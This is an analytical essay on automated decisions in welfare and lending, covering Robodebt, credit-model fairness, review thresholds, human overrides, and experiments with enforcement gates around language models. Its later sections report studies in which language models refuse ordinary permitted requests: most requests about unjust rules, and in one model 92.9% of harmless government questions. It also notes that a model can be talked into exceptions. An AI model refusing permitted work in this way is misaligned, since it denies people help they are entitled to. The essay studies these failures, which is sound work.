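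Income averaging and data matching existed before Robodebt. Staff had used mismatches with tax records to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for the exact amounts paid. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. It put the burden on recipients to disprove the figures.

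Many people couldn't provide the payslips the department demanded. The demands went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect to apply income averaging to most recipients. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaging.

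In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned officials that averaging might not be lawful. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the system's rules matched the law, after officials had given the Ombudsman a false account of how the earlier legal advice related to the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

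The scheme ended only after two recipients took the government to court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, told it that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. That November, the Federal Court declared the same in one of the cases, *Amato*, and the government stopped raising debts solely from averages.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Payments are continuing, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's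 *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". The Commission also faulted the scheme's secrecy and lack of human contact. Its 57 recommendations included a clear path to review where government automates decisions, plain explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with power to audit automated decisions.

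### Would a model have done better?

None of those recommendations is to replace fixed rules with a trained model. Supporters of gates can reply that Robodebt needed a lawful rule and proper review. *The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), for example, argues that Robodebt lacked a governance layer rather than a better model.

Much of this reply is right. Robodebt was not a gate, because its rule created debts instead of blocking them. A lawful gate could have been very short:

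```
on proposed call raise_debt(person, fortnight):

    if actual_income(person, fortnight) is missing:
        return DEFER("no evidence of income for this fortnight")
```

This gate would have stopped the student's debt. Robodebt replaced missing evidence with an average and demanded money instead of failing closed.

A trained model would not have solved the legal problem, because the law required evidence of what a recipient earned. In court submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, one recipient objected that the government was relying on "predictions and speculation" about their fortnightly earnings. A model might have estimated those earnings much more accurately than an average did, but its output would still have been a prediction. A model could properly have helped staff choose which files to examine first, much as the department had previously singled out the files most likely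 to contain an overpayment.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did review Robodebt cases, and they set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The reply is therefore too generous to fixed rules if it implies that nobody reviewed the scheme. The department corrected the cases the tribunal had decided but kept using the same rule for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. For four years, recipients lacked a form of review that could change the rule. The short gate above was also unlikely to appear, because it required the department to write down the legal test that officials had kept out of the Cabinet proposal.

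The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) describes a court ruling on income apportionment, an unlawful method related to Robodebt. The ruling affected more than A$4 billion in welfare debts, some of them decades old, which suggests that a government can apply a faulty formula for a very long time.

Robodebt is strong evidence against applying a rule without checking the facts of each case. It is weaker evidence for learned judgement, because the scheme replaced checks that staff, not a trained model, had made by looking at files and telephoning people.

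### More accurate and less equal

A trained model can also repeat an error across thousands of cases, and greater accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted facts, with more flexible models, including a neural network. The data came from 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within 12 months.

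He measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Logistic regression scored 0.734 and the neural network 0.792, so the neural network would rank about six more pairs in every hundred correctly.

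The disparate-impact ratio compares approval rates between groups:

ratio = approval rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. For a disadvantaged group defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position, the ratio was 0.67 under logistic regression and 0.58 under the neural network. If a lender approved 80% of the comparison group, it would approve about 54% of the disadvantaged group using logistic regression and 46% using the neural network. The neural network, which was the more accurate model, would therefore turn away about 70 more people in every thousand from that group.

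The models did not use sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, but leaving a field out doesn't ensure equal treatment. Other facts in an application can be related to group membership, and a flexible model can find more of those relationships. A gate that takes only five numbers doesn't ensure equal treatment either, since one group may have more seasonal workers or higher existing debts than another.

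Different approval rates don't prove discrimination. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, distinguishes disparity from discrimination, because identifying discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. Courts and regulators have their own tests for disparate impact. A group might have a lower approval rate because more of its members would default. But Alcarva also compared people who did repay, and among them logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group at a rate 16.5 percentage points lower than the others, a gap that higher default rates alone can't explain.

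Two methods reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Reweighing gives some training examples more weight so that group membership no longer predicts repayment in the training data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011. Adversarial debiasing penalises a model when a second model can predict a person's group from the first model's output. It reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still higher than that of plain logistic regression. The results come from a single lender, but they suggest that lenders who measure the disparity and decide to reduce it can make their models considerably fairer without losing much accuracy.

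### Models that recognise a bad rule and still refuse

The case for using a language model in place of a fixed rule depends on the model noticing when a rule shouldn't apply and acting accordingly. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested something close to this. They used a language model to help write 1,290 fictional requests from users who want to get round a rule. Some of the rules are fair. Others come from an authority with no right to impose them, are unjust or absurd, are applied unfairly, or ought to allow an exception. The rule-makers range from governments to landlords, and 61 of the cases involve creditors or insurers.

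The researchers gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. They counted even a sympathetic reply as a refusal if it gave the user no practical help. This differs from a gate's refusal, which blocks an action. When the rule did not deserve compliance, the models refused 75.4% of the time. The rate was still 59.6% after the researchers excluded requests for information that could be dangerous in other ways.

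In 57.5% of the cases with a bad rule, the model's reply included some discussion of whether the rule deserved compliance, but most of those replies still gave no practical help. That percentage is probably too high, because another language model classified the replies, and human reviewers found that it identified such discussion too often. The reviewers agreed closely with it on which replies were refusals.

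Claude and Gemini models distinguished best between bad and fair rules, although Grok 4 was more willing to help. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules, the highest rate, but also with 33.5% of those about fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with about 8% to 11% of the requests about bad rules. No model combined a high rate of help against bad rules with a low rate against fair ones. These models were from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

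The study has only limited relevance to lending. A lender doesn't want an agent to help applicants evade its cap, and an agent with written authority to make exceptions might make them more readily than a chatbot with no instructions. The study's cases all involved obvious injustice, while the roofer's case is only awkward. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a model will be flexible because it can explain why flexibility is appropriate. A model might explain clearly why the roofer's summer savings matter and still recommend a decline because the winter ratio is 95%.

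In *Blind Refusal*, from the newsletter Philosophy of Computing, Pattison and Lazar argue that developers should train models to judge which rules deserve obedience, instead of training them to follow rules more strictly. That would help in the roofer's case, but it would also make Baracaldo's warning against relying on a model to guard itself more important, because a model that can decide the cap is unreasonable for the roofer can also be persuaded to decide this for someone without a good case.

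### Who can see the mistake

Someone who knows a fixed rule and the facts of one affected case can easily recognise a mistake in the rule. Under Robodebt, few people knew both. Recipients knew when they had worked, but their debt notices didn't explain the calculation. The officials who did know the calculation had stopped collecting the payslips that would have shown it was wrong. Publishing the rule, as the Royal Commission recommended, would have let a recipient with a few old payslips find the error in an afternoon. After the court's declaration, the government could use its records to identify the other people with averaged debts and refund them.

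The roofer is in a similar position. If the lender says only that debt payments are too high, the roofer may accept the decision. If it also says that it assumed an income of $2,000 a month, the roofer can see what went wrong and send a tax return. The lender may never notice the mistake on its own.

Mistakes by a trained model can be harder for an applicant to detect. Someone the neural network turns down sees only their own decision, and nothing in their file would reveal a ratio of 0.58. Calculating that ratio requires the results of many applications and each applicant's group. A lender has the results but may not know the groups, and an outside researcher usually has neither unless the lender cooperates. Reading the model's explanations wouldn't necessarily help, since each one could look reasonable on its own.

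The bad loans that human underwriters made just below 125% were on the lender's books, but those loans alone don't show whether the underwriter or the economy was responsible. Jansen and colleagues could tell the difference because the lender had randomly sent comparable applications to a machine.

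## The case for dividing cases among rules, models and people

People who want fixed rules to have the final say still leave some questions to a model, and a lender that trusts its credit model still refuses an application with no identity document. A third position is to divide the cases deliberately, so that rules decide the clear ones, a model decides the ambiguous ones, and people decide those the model should not. The lender would refuse an applicant whose debts would take 70% of income, because that exceeds the cap. It would use the credit model for an applicant at 38% with a patchy credit history, and send the roofer's application to a person, who can ask about savings.

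The green, yellow and red results that Quirini and colleagues describe are one way to divide cases. Tian Lu, who studies lending at Arizona State University, outlines another in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), in which the algorithm handles routine decisions and people overrule it only under written protocols. Lu wants lenders to define who has authority to decide, set rules for overrides, and regularly check how those choices affect wrongful approvals and rejections.

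Almost anyone could agree with dividing cases among rules, models and people, because the position covers both a lender that sends 1% of cases to people and one that sends 60%. Its supporters therefore have to say which cases should go to each and who decides.

### Between the rule and the model

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that divides the work according to where the evidence is. Code checks facts such as dates and amounts in the records that tools return. A decision model, which gives probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, handles questions that depend on the conversation. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. For a loan, code would calculate the debt ratio and the decision model would judge whether the applicant had agreed to a 60-month term.

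A language model wrote JevAct's questions from the policy. The developers then dropped any question for which the decision model confidently found violations in more than 10% of trial calls, because they took this as a sign that the evidence wasn't enough to answer it. In lending, this filter could drop the wrong questions, such as one about a required document that an agent really did skip in 15% of its proposals.

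JevAct also limits how long it can hold up an agent. After flagging two proposed actions in a row, it lets the third through unchecked. A lender would need to change this so that the case goes to a person instead.

The developers had more trouble deciding when the agent should hand a case to a person. JevAct includes a check meant to stop an agent from giving up on a customer too early. The developers switched it off for a set of simulated airline tasks because it flagged 26% of hand-offs in cases the agent had otherwise solved.

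### The review band

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gave an optimum rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject a case, which means leaving it unclassified. For a loan, this means deferring the decision, not declining the loan. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for rejection, the rule for two classes has thresholds at *c* and 1 − *c*, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. With *c* at 0.2, the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, no if it is below 20%, and defers everything in between.

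A lender's two mistakes have different costs, so its thresholds are different. Let *p* be the chance that the applicant defaults, *L* the loss from a default, *M* the margin lost by turning away a good borrower, and *R* the cost of a review. Compared with perfect foresight, approving the loan has an expected cost of *pL* and declining it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*M*. Review by someone who is always right costs *R*. Review is therefore the cheapest choice when both of these hold:

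```
R < pL          which means   p > R/L
R < (1 − p)M    which means   p < 1 − R/M
```

Suppose, for illustration, that a default on the $12,000 loan costs the lender $6,000, a good borrower brings in $900 after expenses, and a review costs $150. The review band then runs from a 2.5% to an 83% chance of default. Without review, the lender would approve applicants below 13% and decline the rest.

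Few lenders would pay to review someone with an 80% chance of default. The formula recommends it because a perfect reviewer would find the one applicant in five who would repay. Real reviewers make mistakes. If they decide wrongly on a share *e* of both good and bad cases, the cost of review and the ends of the band become:

```
cost of review = R + e[pL + (1 − p)M]

lower end = (R + eM) / ((1 − e)L + eM)
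upper end = ((1 − e)M − R) / (eL + (1 − e)M)
```

With errors in 30% of cases, the range is 9.4% (420/4,470) to 19.8% (480/2,430). The last column below shows how much a review saves on an applicant at 13%, where the saving is largest.

| Reviewer errors | Review band | Saving at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% to 83% | $633 |
| 10% | 4.4% to 47% | $476 |
| 20% | 6.6% to 30% | $320 |
| 30% | 9.4% to 19.8% | $163 |
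| 40% | 12.9% to 13.3% | $7 |

The band disappears when the reviewers' error rate passes about 40%, although a 40% error rate is still better than a coin toss. A lender therefore can't tell where the band should be unless it knows its reviewers' error rate.

The result also depends on whose costs the formula includes. *M* is the lender's lost margin and leaves out the harm to a good applicant who is turned away. If the lender valued that harm at $600, *M* would be $1,500 and the band at 30% errors would run from 12.9% to 31.6%. Applicants at 25% would be reviewed instead of declined. (A default hurts the borrower too, and counting that would raise *L*.) So setting the boundary partly means deciding how much the applicant's interests count, and a data scientist shouldn't do that alone.

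Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Suppose a credit model puts an applicant's risk at 6% when it is really 12%. With reviewers who err 30% of the time, the case should go to a reviewer, but the lender approves it without review.

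Some of these errors occur because the applicant is unlike anyone in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where a model can't tell the classes apart, from novelty rejection, for cases too different from its training examples. A review band detects only ambiguity. A model trained on salaried employees might confidently assign a 2% risk to someone paid in a foreign currency, so the lender needs a separate test for unfamiliar cases.

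### Learning to defer

The review band is based on how uncertain the model is, but the lender also needs to know whether a person would do better. The roofer and an applicant with a tangle of business debts might both have a 13% chance of default. A loan officer can learn something useful by asking the roofer about savings, but might judge the tangled debts less accurately than the model would. The underwriters whom Jansen and colleagues studied did worst relative to the machine on risky, complex loans, so the band could send people the cases where they compare least well with the model.

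Learning to defer is a method for training a system to tell such cases apart. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain the standard version. A classifier predicts the answer, and a second component, called the rejector, decides whether to use that prediction or ask an expert. Training penalises the classifier's mistakes on the cases the system keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The best policy is to defer whenever

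P(expert is right) ≥ P(model's most likely answer is right)

for the case at hand. If the model predicts that both applicants will repay, it has an 87% chance of being right about each. Suppose the officer has a 92% chance of being right about the roofer and a 75% chance with the tangled debts. The system would defer the roofer's case and keep the other. This version treats all mistakes as equally costly, so a lender would also have to weight them by *L* and *M*.

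A fixed threshold needs a risk estimate and costs. Learning to defer also needs a record of experts' past decisions and the correct answers for those cases. Lenders have trouble supplying the correct answers for applicants they declined.

The expert's accuracy can also change over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts to match. It did better than standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. But in lending, it can take a year or more to find out that an officer's decisions were bad at a particular time of day.

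*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait for feedback by assuming that a reviewer's accuracy depends on workload. In one simulation, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% as the reviewer warms up, then falls towards 50% as cases accumulate. The system learns to save the reviewer for the cases where they help most, within limits on how many it may defer. The fatigue curves draw on psychology research, but the reviewers are simulated.

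Under this design, the system decides hard cases itself once the reviewer is tired. This is a problem for regulated decisions, because a person could decide one application in the morning and the system could decide another with an identical file that afternoon. A lender could hold the second case until the next day, but this would delay the decision.

### Loan officers who can overrule a credit model

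In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested human discretion in a randomised experiment with 428 companies that let business customers pay later. All used a platform whose neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. In late 2018, about half of the companies gained a slider for raising or lowering the limit and were told to use their expertise and private information. The others could still depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

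Companies with the slider moved credit between customers without lending more overall. Their payment defaults fell 13% more than the control group's. A default here meant a payment up to 30 days late, which is much milder than failing to repay a loan. The improvement was concentrated among private firms with no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or private firms on social media. This suggests that people helped where they knew things the model had no data on.

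Discretion made payment performance worse where many lenders competed for a customer. Companies with the slider also had a much larger rise in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The abstract of the published article, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports only that the effects were more pronounced in competitive markets. The experiment tracked performance for just two months, and Costello served on the platform's advisory board. The credit was also interest-free, so the results may not carry over to consumer loans.

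*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. An AI model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The 18,490 loans approved in 2024 earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the model's recommendations.

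That comparison probably makes the officers look better than they were. They lent about 27% more per loan than the model recommended, and the estimate assumes that smaller loans would have defaulted at the same rate. The model also recommended declining 61% of these loans, and the estimate assumes that the company would have lent that money to other borrowers at an average rate. The officers' average contribution was only 0.21% of the amount lent, and they reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

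The differences between loans are more informative than the average. The officers' contribution was higher by 0.46% of the amount lent when their notes mentioned support from the borrower's family, which wasn't among the model's inputs. It was lower by 1% when officer and borrower came from the same hometown, and by 0.7% when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues. It was lower by almost 1.5% when the borrower also had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues think the model handles such complicated cases better than officers do, and that officers trust it too little.

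People can also improve a model's decisions by noticing when its reasoning is inconsistent. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone.

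Lu told ASU News that the gains came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons didn't disagree with it much more often, but they chose better when to disagree, especially when the factors it highlighted seemed inconsistent. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. A lender could therefore send a case to a human reviewer when the model's reasons conflict, even if its score is well outside the review band.

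### When review becomes a formality

The main objection to this position is that people stop reviewing properly when there are too many cases. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and defers a third of them. At half an hour each, the reviews take about 1,670 hours, enough full-time work for ten or eleven people. If the lender employs only three reviewers, each case gets less than nine minutes, and the easiest way to keep up is to accept whatever the model suggests. A reviewer who always does this adds $150 to the cost of every case and changes no outcomes. Review is then not worth its cost at any level of risk, although the lender's records show that a person approved each decision.

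An accurate AI, like a high volume of cases, can make reviewers less careful. Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI gets better, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. A reviewer who has seen the AI be right 200 times in a row may not read the next file closely.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at a large European savings bank in which customers were more likely to follow AI investment advice when a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers who relied on the advice ended up better off. But if a person's involvement is what persuades customers, they may not notice when a review is only a formality, and it might persuade them too.

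Supporters of dividing the work reply that the lender should defer fewer cases and document them better. This partly answers Dell'Acqua's argument. People who check every decision will usually find that the model was right, so they have less reason to pay attention than people who see only cases selected because the model is weak on them. Useful information about a case also helps. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists did better when given contextual information about a case, while AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

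When officers at the Chinese lender wrote long notes, their contribution was higher by 0.37% of the loan amount, a difference larger than their average contribution on all loans. But officers probably write more when they have learned something useful, so a rule requiring long notes might only lead officers to pad them.

The officers also suffered from fatigue, even though their volume was low. They each approved an average of 792 loans in 2024, or about three per working day, and rejected an unknown number of applications. Their contribution was 0.23% lower for loans approved during the two busiest hours of the day, a drop slightly larger than the average contribution.

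In July 2024 the company began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of the loans they approved. Afterwards, the officers' private information added more to profits and hometown ties did less damage, but the effects of fatigue and distrust of the model got worse. Fewer and better-documented deferrals therefore seem likely to make review more useful, but they don't guarantee that reviewers exercise independent judgement.

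A lender can test whether reviewers are following the model's recommendation by hiding it from them in a random sample of deferred cases. If reviewers agree with the model much less often in those cases than in the rest, they have probably been following it.

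## What experiments show about rules enforced outside the model

A researcher can test whether a gate improves decisions by running the same model on the same cases twice, once with the policy only in its instructions and once with code that enforces the policy. The result depends heavily on how the researcher defines a correct answer. If the $12,000 approval counts as wrong because debt would take 42% of income, a gate with a 40% limit is automatically right to block it. If the correct answer depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, the same gate could be right or wrong. Experiments on gates tend to judge answers against written rules, which makes it easier for a gate to do well.

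### 300 invented cases at Santander

The experiment closest to lending is in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (May 2026), by José Manuel de la Chica Rodríguez and Carlos Martí-González of Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group. The two researchers were testing controls they had designed themselves. A bank has good reason to learn which controls work, but it also benefits if regulators believe it can automate safely.

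One experiment used 300 synthetic cases, with 60 each of credit approval, fraud alerts, sanctions screening, money-laundering review and concentration risk (too much exposure to one borrower or sector). Each case had a risk score from 0 to 1, a score for how complete the file was, a dollar amount and up to five warning flags. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of 2026. It had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case, and give reasons.

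In the text-only version, the model read the policy in its prompt and interpreted it. The other version added eight gates. Some of them handled incomplete files, large amounts and sanctions flags, as described earlier. The others worked like this:

- A money-laundering flag with a risk score above 0.7 led to a decline.
- Two or more severe flags with a risk score above 0.6 also led to a decline.
- Three or more flags of any type with a risk score above 0.85 led to an escalation.
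- An insider flag led to an escalation whatever the risk score.

Together the gates decided 32.7% of the baseline cases. This version also had three features that were not gates. A program rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive, and escalated the case after two failed retries. The system generated three candidate decisions before the model scored them, so that the model couldn't leave an option out. It also hid the random seed for this step from the model until scoring ended.

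The main measure of correct decisions was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every decision matches the correct answer and about 0 if the decisions are no better than chance. For a choice between approving and declining, the formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP is the number of correct declines, TN the number of correct approvals, FP the number of wrong declines and FN the number of wrong approvals. Suppose a lender should approve 90 of 100 applications. A system that approves all 100 is right 90% of the time, but its MCC is 0 because it can't tell the two groups apart. A system that correctly approves 86 and correctly declines 5 is right 91% of the time and has an MCC of 0.48. The Santander study used a version of the measure that covers all five decisions.

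The researchers also altered the cases in three ways to see how each version coped. An "empty" deferral in this table is one whose explanation gives a human reviewer too little to act on:

| Cases | MCC, text only | MCC, with gates | Empty deferrals, text only | Empty deferrals, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.433 | 0.884 | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Risk scores raised slightly | 0.437 | 0.830 | 50.0% | 13.5% |
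| Information removed | 0.204 | 0.285 | 45.3% | 8.8% |
| Scores moved close to the thresholds | 0.294 | 0.534 | 46.5% | 25.6% |

The version with gates did better in every row. The study attributes this to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model. It also concludes that accuracy and the quality of explanations should be measured separately, because the gates kept deferrals informative even when accuracy collapsed.

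### An answer key that resembles the gates

A scoring rule set the correct answers using the same variables as the gates. For example, the correct answer was "decline" if the risk score was above 0.85 and "approve" if it was below 0.3, with further conditions for flags and completeness. The gates also use 0.85 and nearby values such as 0.9 and 0.7. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether a system applies thresholds like those in the answer key. Nobody at the bank judged the cases, and the cases have no outcomes such as default or repayment.

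The scoring rule produced a clear answer for only about 40% of the 300 cases, and the accuracy figures seem to cover only those. An accuracy calculated over all 300 cases and rounded to three decimal places would end in 0, 3 or 7, and none of the eight published accuracies does. Seven of the eight match a whole number of cases out of 121, which is about 40% of 300. If the figures cover only those 121 cases, the text-only model got about 51 right and the version with gates got 110. The MCC of 0.88 would then not measure performance on the ambiguous cases, where a lender most needs good judgement.

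The scoring also partly explains the drop to 0.285 when information went missing. The researchers fixed the correct answers before they removed anything. They then multiplied each completeness score by a random number between 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the average from 0.52 to about 0.26, below the 0.3 at which a gate defers incomplete files. The gate could therefore defer a case whose correct answer was "approve" because it had lost half its information. A careful bank might well want that deferral, but the researchers scored it as a mistake, so the low score may be due more to the answer key than to the gates. The margins of error for the two versions also overlap in this row, so the result doesn't show that the gates helped accuracy when files were incomplete.

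The study did not test a program consisting only of the gates, which could have decided its third of the cases and sent the rest to a person. If that program had done as well on the clear cases, the language model would have added nothing to them. The study did run four further tests that each disabled one part of the design, but none removed the gates, and the published results of those tests don't include accuracy. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement in MCC came from the gates and how much from generating three candidates and choosing among them.

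### What makes a deferral useful

A program gave each deferral three scores from 0 to 1, for whether it named details of the case, explained why those details prevented a decision, and stated what would resolve the case. It based the scores on surface features such as numbers, length, and phrases like "due to" or "additional information". A deferral counted as empty if either of the first two scores was below 0.3. In one deferral, the model cited "the complexity of the situation" but named no flag or figure, so the deferral scored 0.25 for detail and counted as empty.

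The program didn't score the deferrals that gates wrote. The researchers gave them a perfect score of 1 on every measure because the gates' templates quote the exact value and threshold. One template reports that a file's completeness is 0.112 and the minimum is 0.15. That is more useful than a remark about complexity, but it doesn't tell a clerk whether to ask for a payslip or a bank statement. According to the study's introduction, a deferral should state which data is missing. A gate that returned "income not verified" would meet this standard better than the completeness template.

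With the gates in place, about 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote itself were still empty, so the gates did not make the model explain itself better. The share of all deferrals that were empty fell to 7.4% because the total included template deferrals, which were never empty. These two percentages imply that the model wrote about 18% of the deferrals and that the other 82% came from templates. The published figures are not quite consistent, because the template deferrals all scored 1 for informativeness, which should make the average score at least 0.82, but the reported average is 0.766.

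The fall from 27.3% to 7.4% is also statistically weak, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 6. The text-only model rarely deferred, and its 27.3% and margin of error are consistent with 3 empty deferrals out of 11. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers removed information. The evidence for the improvement in baseline MCC is much stronger, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.54.

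Another test matters more to a lender than the headline results. The researchers rewrote each case, keeping the numbers the same but reversing the order of the fields and softening the language about risk. This changed 33% of the text-only model's decisions and 26% of the decisions made with gates. The gates left about two-thirds of the cases to the model, and an applicant in that group could still get a different answer because of how a clerk wrote up the file.

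The study supports the narrow conclusion that, if a bank can write down the correct answer as a set of thresholds, code applies them much more reliably than Llama 3.1 70B does from a prompt. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes from the prompt alone, which would shrink the gap, but the study tested only one model.

### Ten models and 146 questions to the government

The Flinders University study, published in June 2026, tested more models but did not test a gate, meaning code that blocks an action. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave ten models from five companies 146 questions that people in South Australia might ask about matters such as court procedure, housing or bushfire preparation. The correct response to 16 of the questions was a refusal. The researchers ran each model alone, with two types of document search, and inside a wrapper they call a harness.

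The harness has three parts. A short program called a policy gate adds requirements to the prompt based on the question's category and risk level. A registry limits the search to 951 government sources. A response format gives the model fields to fill in, such as whether it is refusing and whether a person should review the answer. A parser flags responses that don't follow the format but doesn't block them. In Baracaldo's terms, this is still mostly soft enforcement, because it depends on the model following the added instructions.

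The table shows how often the models refused. It also shows how far they agreed on what to refuse, measured as the number of questions that both models in a pair refused divided by the number that at least one of them refused:

| Set-up | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Spread in points | Agreement, all 146 questions | Agreement, 103 questions with no label cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
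| Model alone | 1.4% | 97.3% | 95.9 | 0.186 | 0.127 |
| Ordinary search | 2.1% | 39.7% | 37.7 | 0.130 | 0.073 |
| Stronger search | 2.1% | 37.0% | 34.9 | 0.138 | 0.087 |
| Harness | 6.8% | 28.8% | 21.9 | 0.326 | 0.105 |

The last column matters because the harness received some of the answers. If the benchmark labelled a question "refusal expected", the harness could add an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and mark the refusal field "yes". It did something similar for questions labelled as high-risk or as needing escalation. In real use, another system would have to predict these labels and would sometimes get them wrong. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose this and describe the added text as mainly about format. They also recalculated the results for the 103 questions that triggered none of these cues. On those questions, models using the harness agreed slightly less than models working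 alone, but more than models using search.

The cues also make it impossible to tell how much the harness improved the models' choice of which questions to refuse. The study measures that choice with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of necessary refusals that the model made. F1 rose for all ten models, including from 0 to 0.65 for GPT-5.5. But every question that required a refusal had the label that could trigger the cue, so there were no uncued questions of that kind to test.

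When recalculated on the 103 questions, the spread still fell, to 18.5 points, and the reduction relative to the models alone was larger than on the full set. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the highest refusal rate, makes the reduction smaller but doesn't remove it. A narrow spread doesn't rule out poor decisions, since ten models that each wrongly refused the same 16 questions would have no spread.

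### One model's refusals of harmless questions

None of the 56 low-risk questions called for a refusal, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92.9% of them on its own and none with the harness. The label cues can't directly explain this result, because they never included an instruction to refuse a low-risk question. The design as a whole may deserve the credit, but there are three other possible explanations.

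The harness always included the instruction to "prefer bounded answers over refusal". That instruction alone might have prevented many of the refusals, and a developer could put it in any prompt. The model also had no documents when it worked alone, so it may have declined to state local rules it couldn't check. With ordinary search, no model's overall refusal rate exceeded 39.7%, so Opus must have refused far less often once it had sources.

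The researchers also counted refusals differently with and without the harness. Without it, there was no structured answer to read, so their program searched for phrases such as "I cannot" or "not appropriate". It would count a reply as a refusal if the model wrote that it couldn't find something in a passage but then gave general help. With the harness, the program nearly always read a yes-or-no field in which the model reported whether it had refused. A model that answered "no" but hedged so much that its reply was useless would count as having answered. The fall in refusals is so large that some of it is probably real, but 92.9 points is likely an overestimate.

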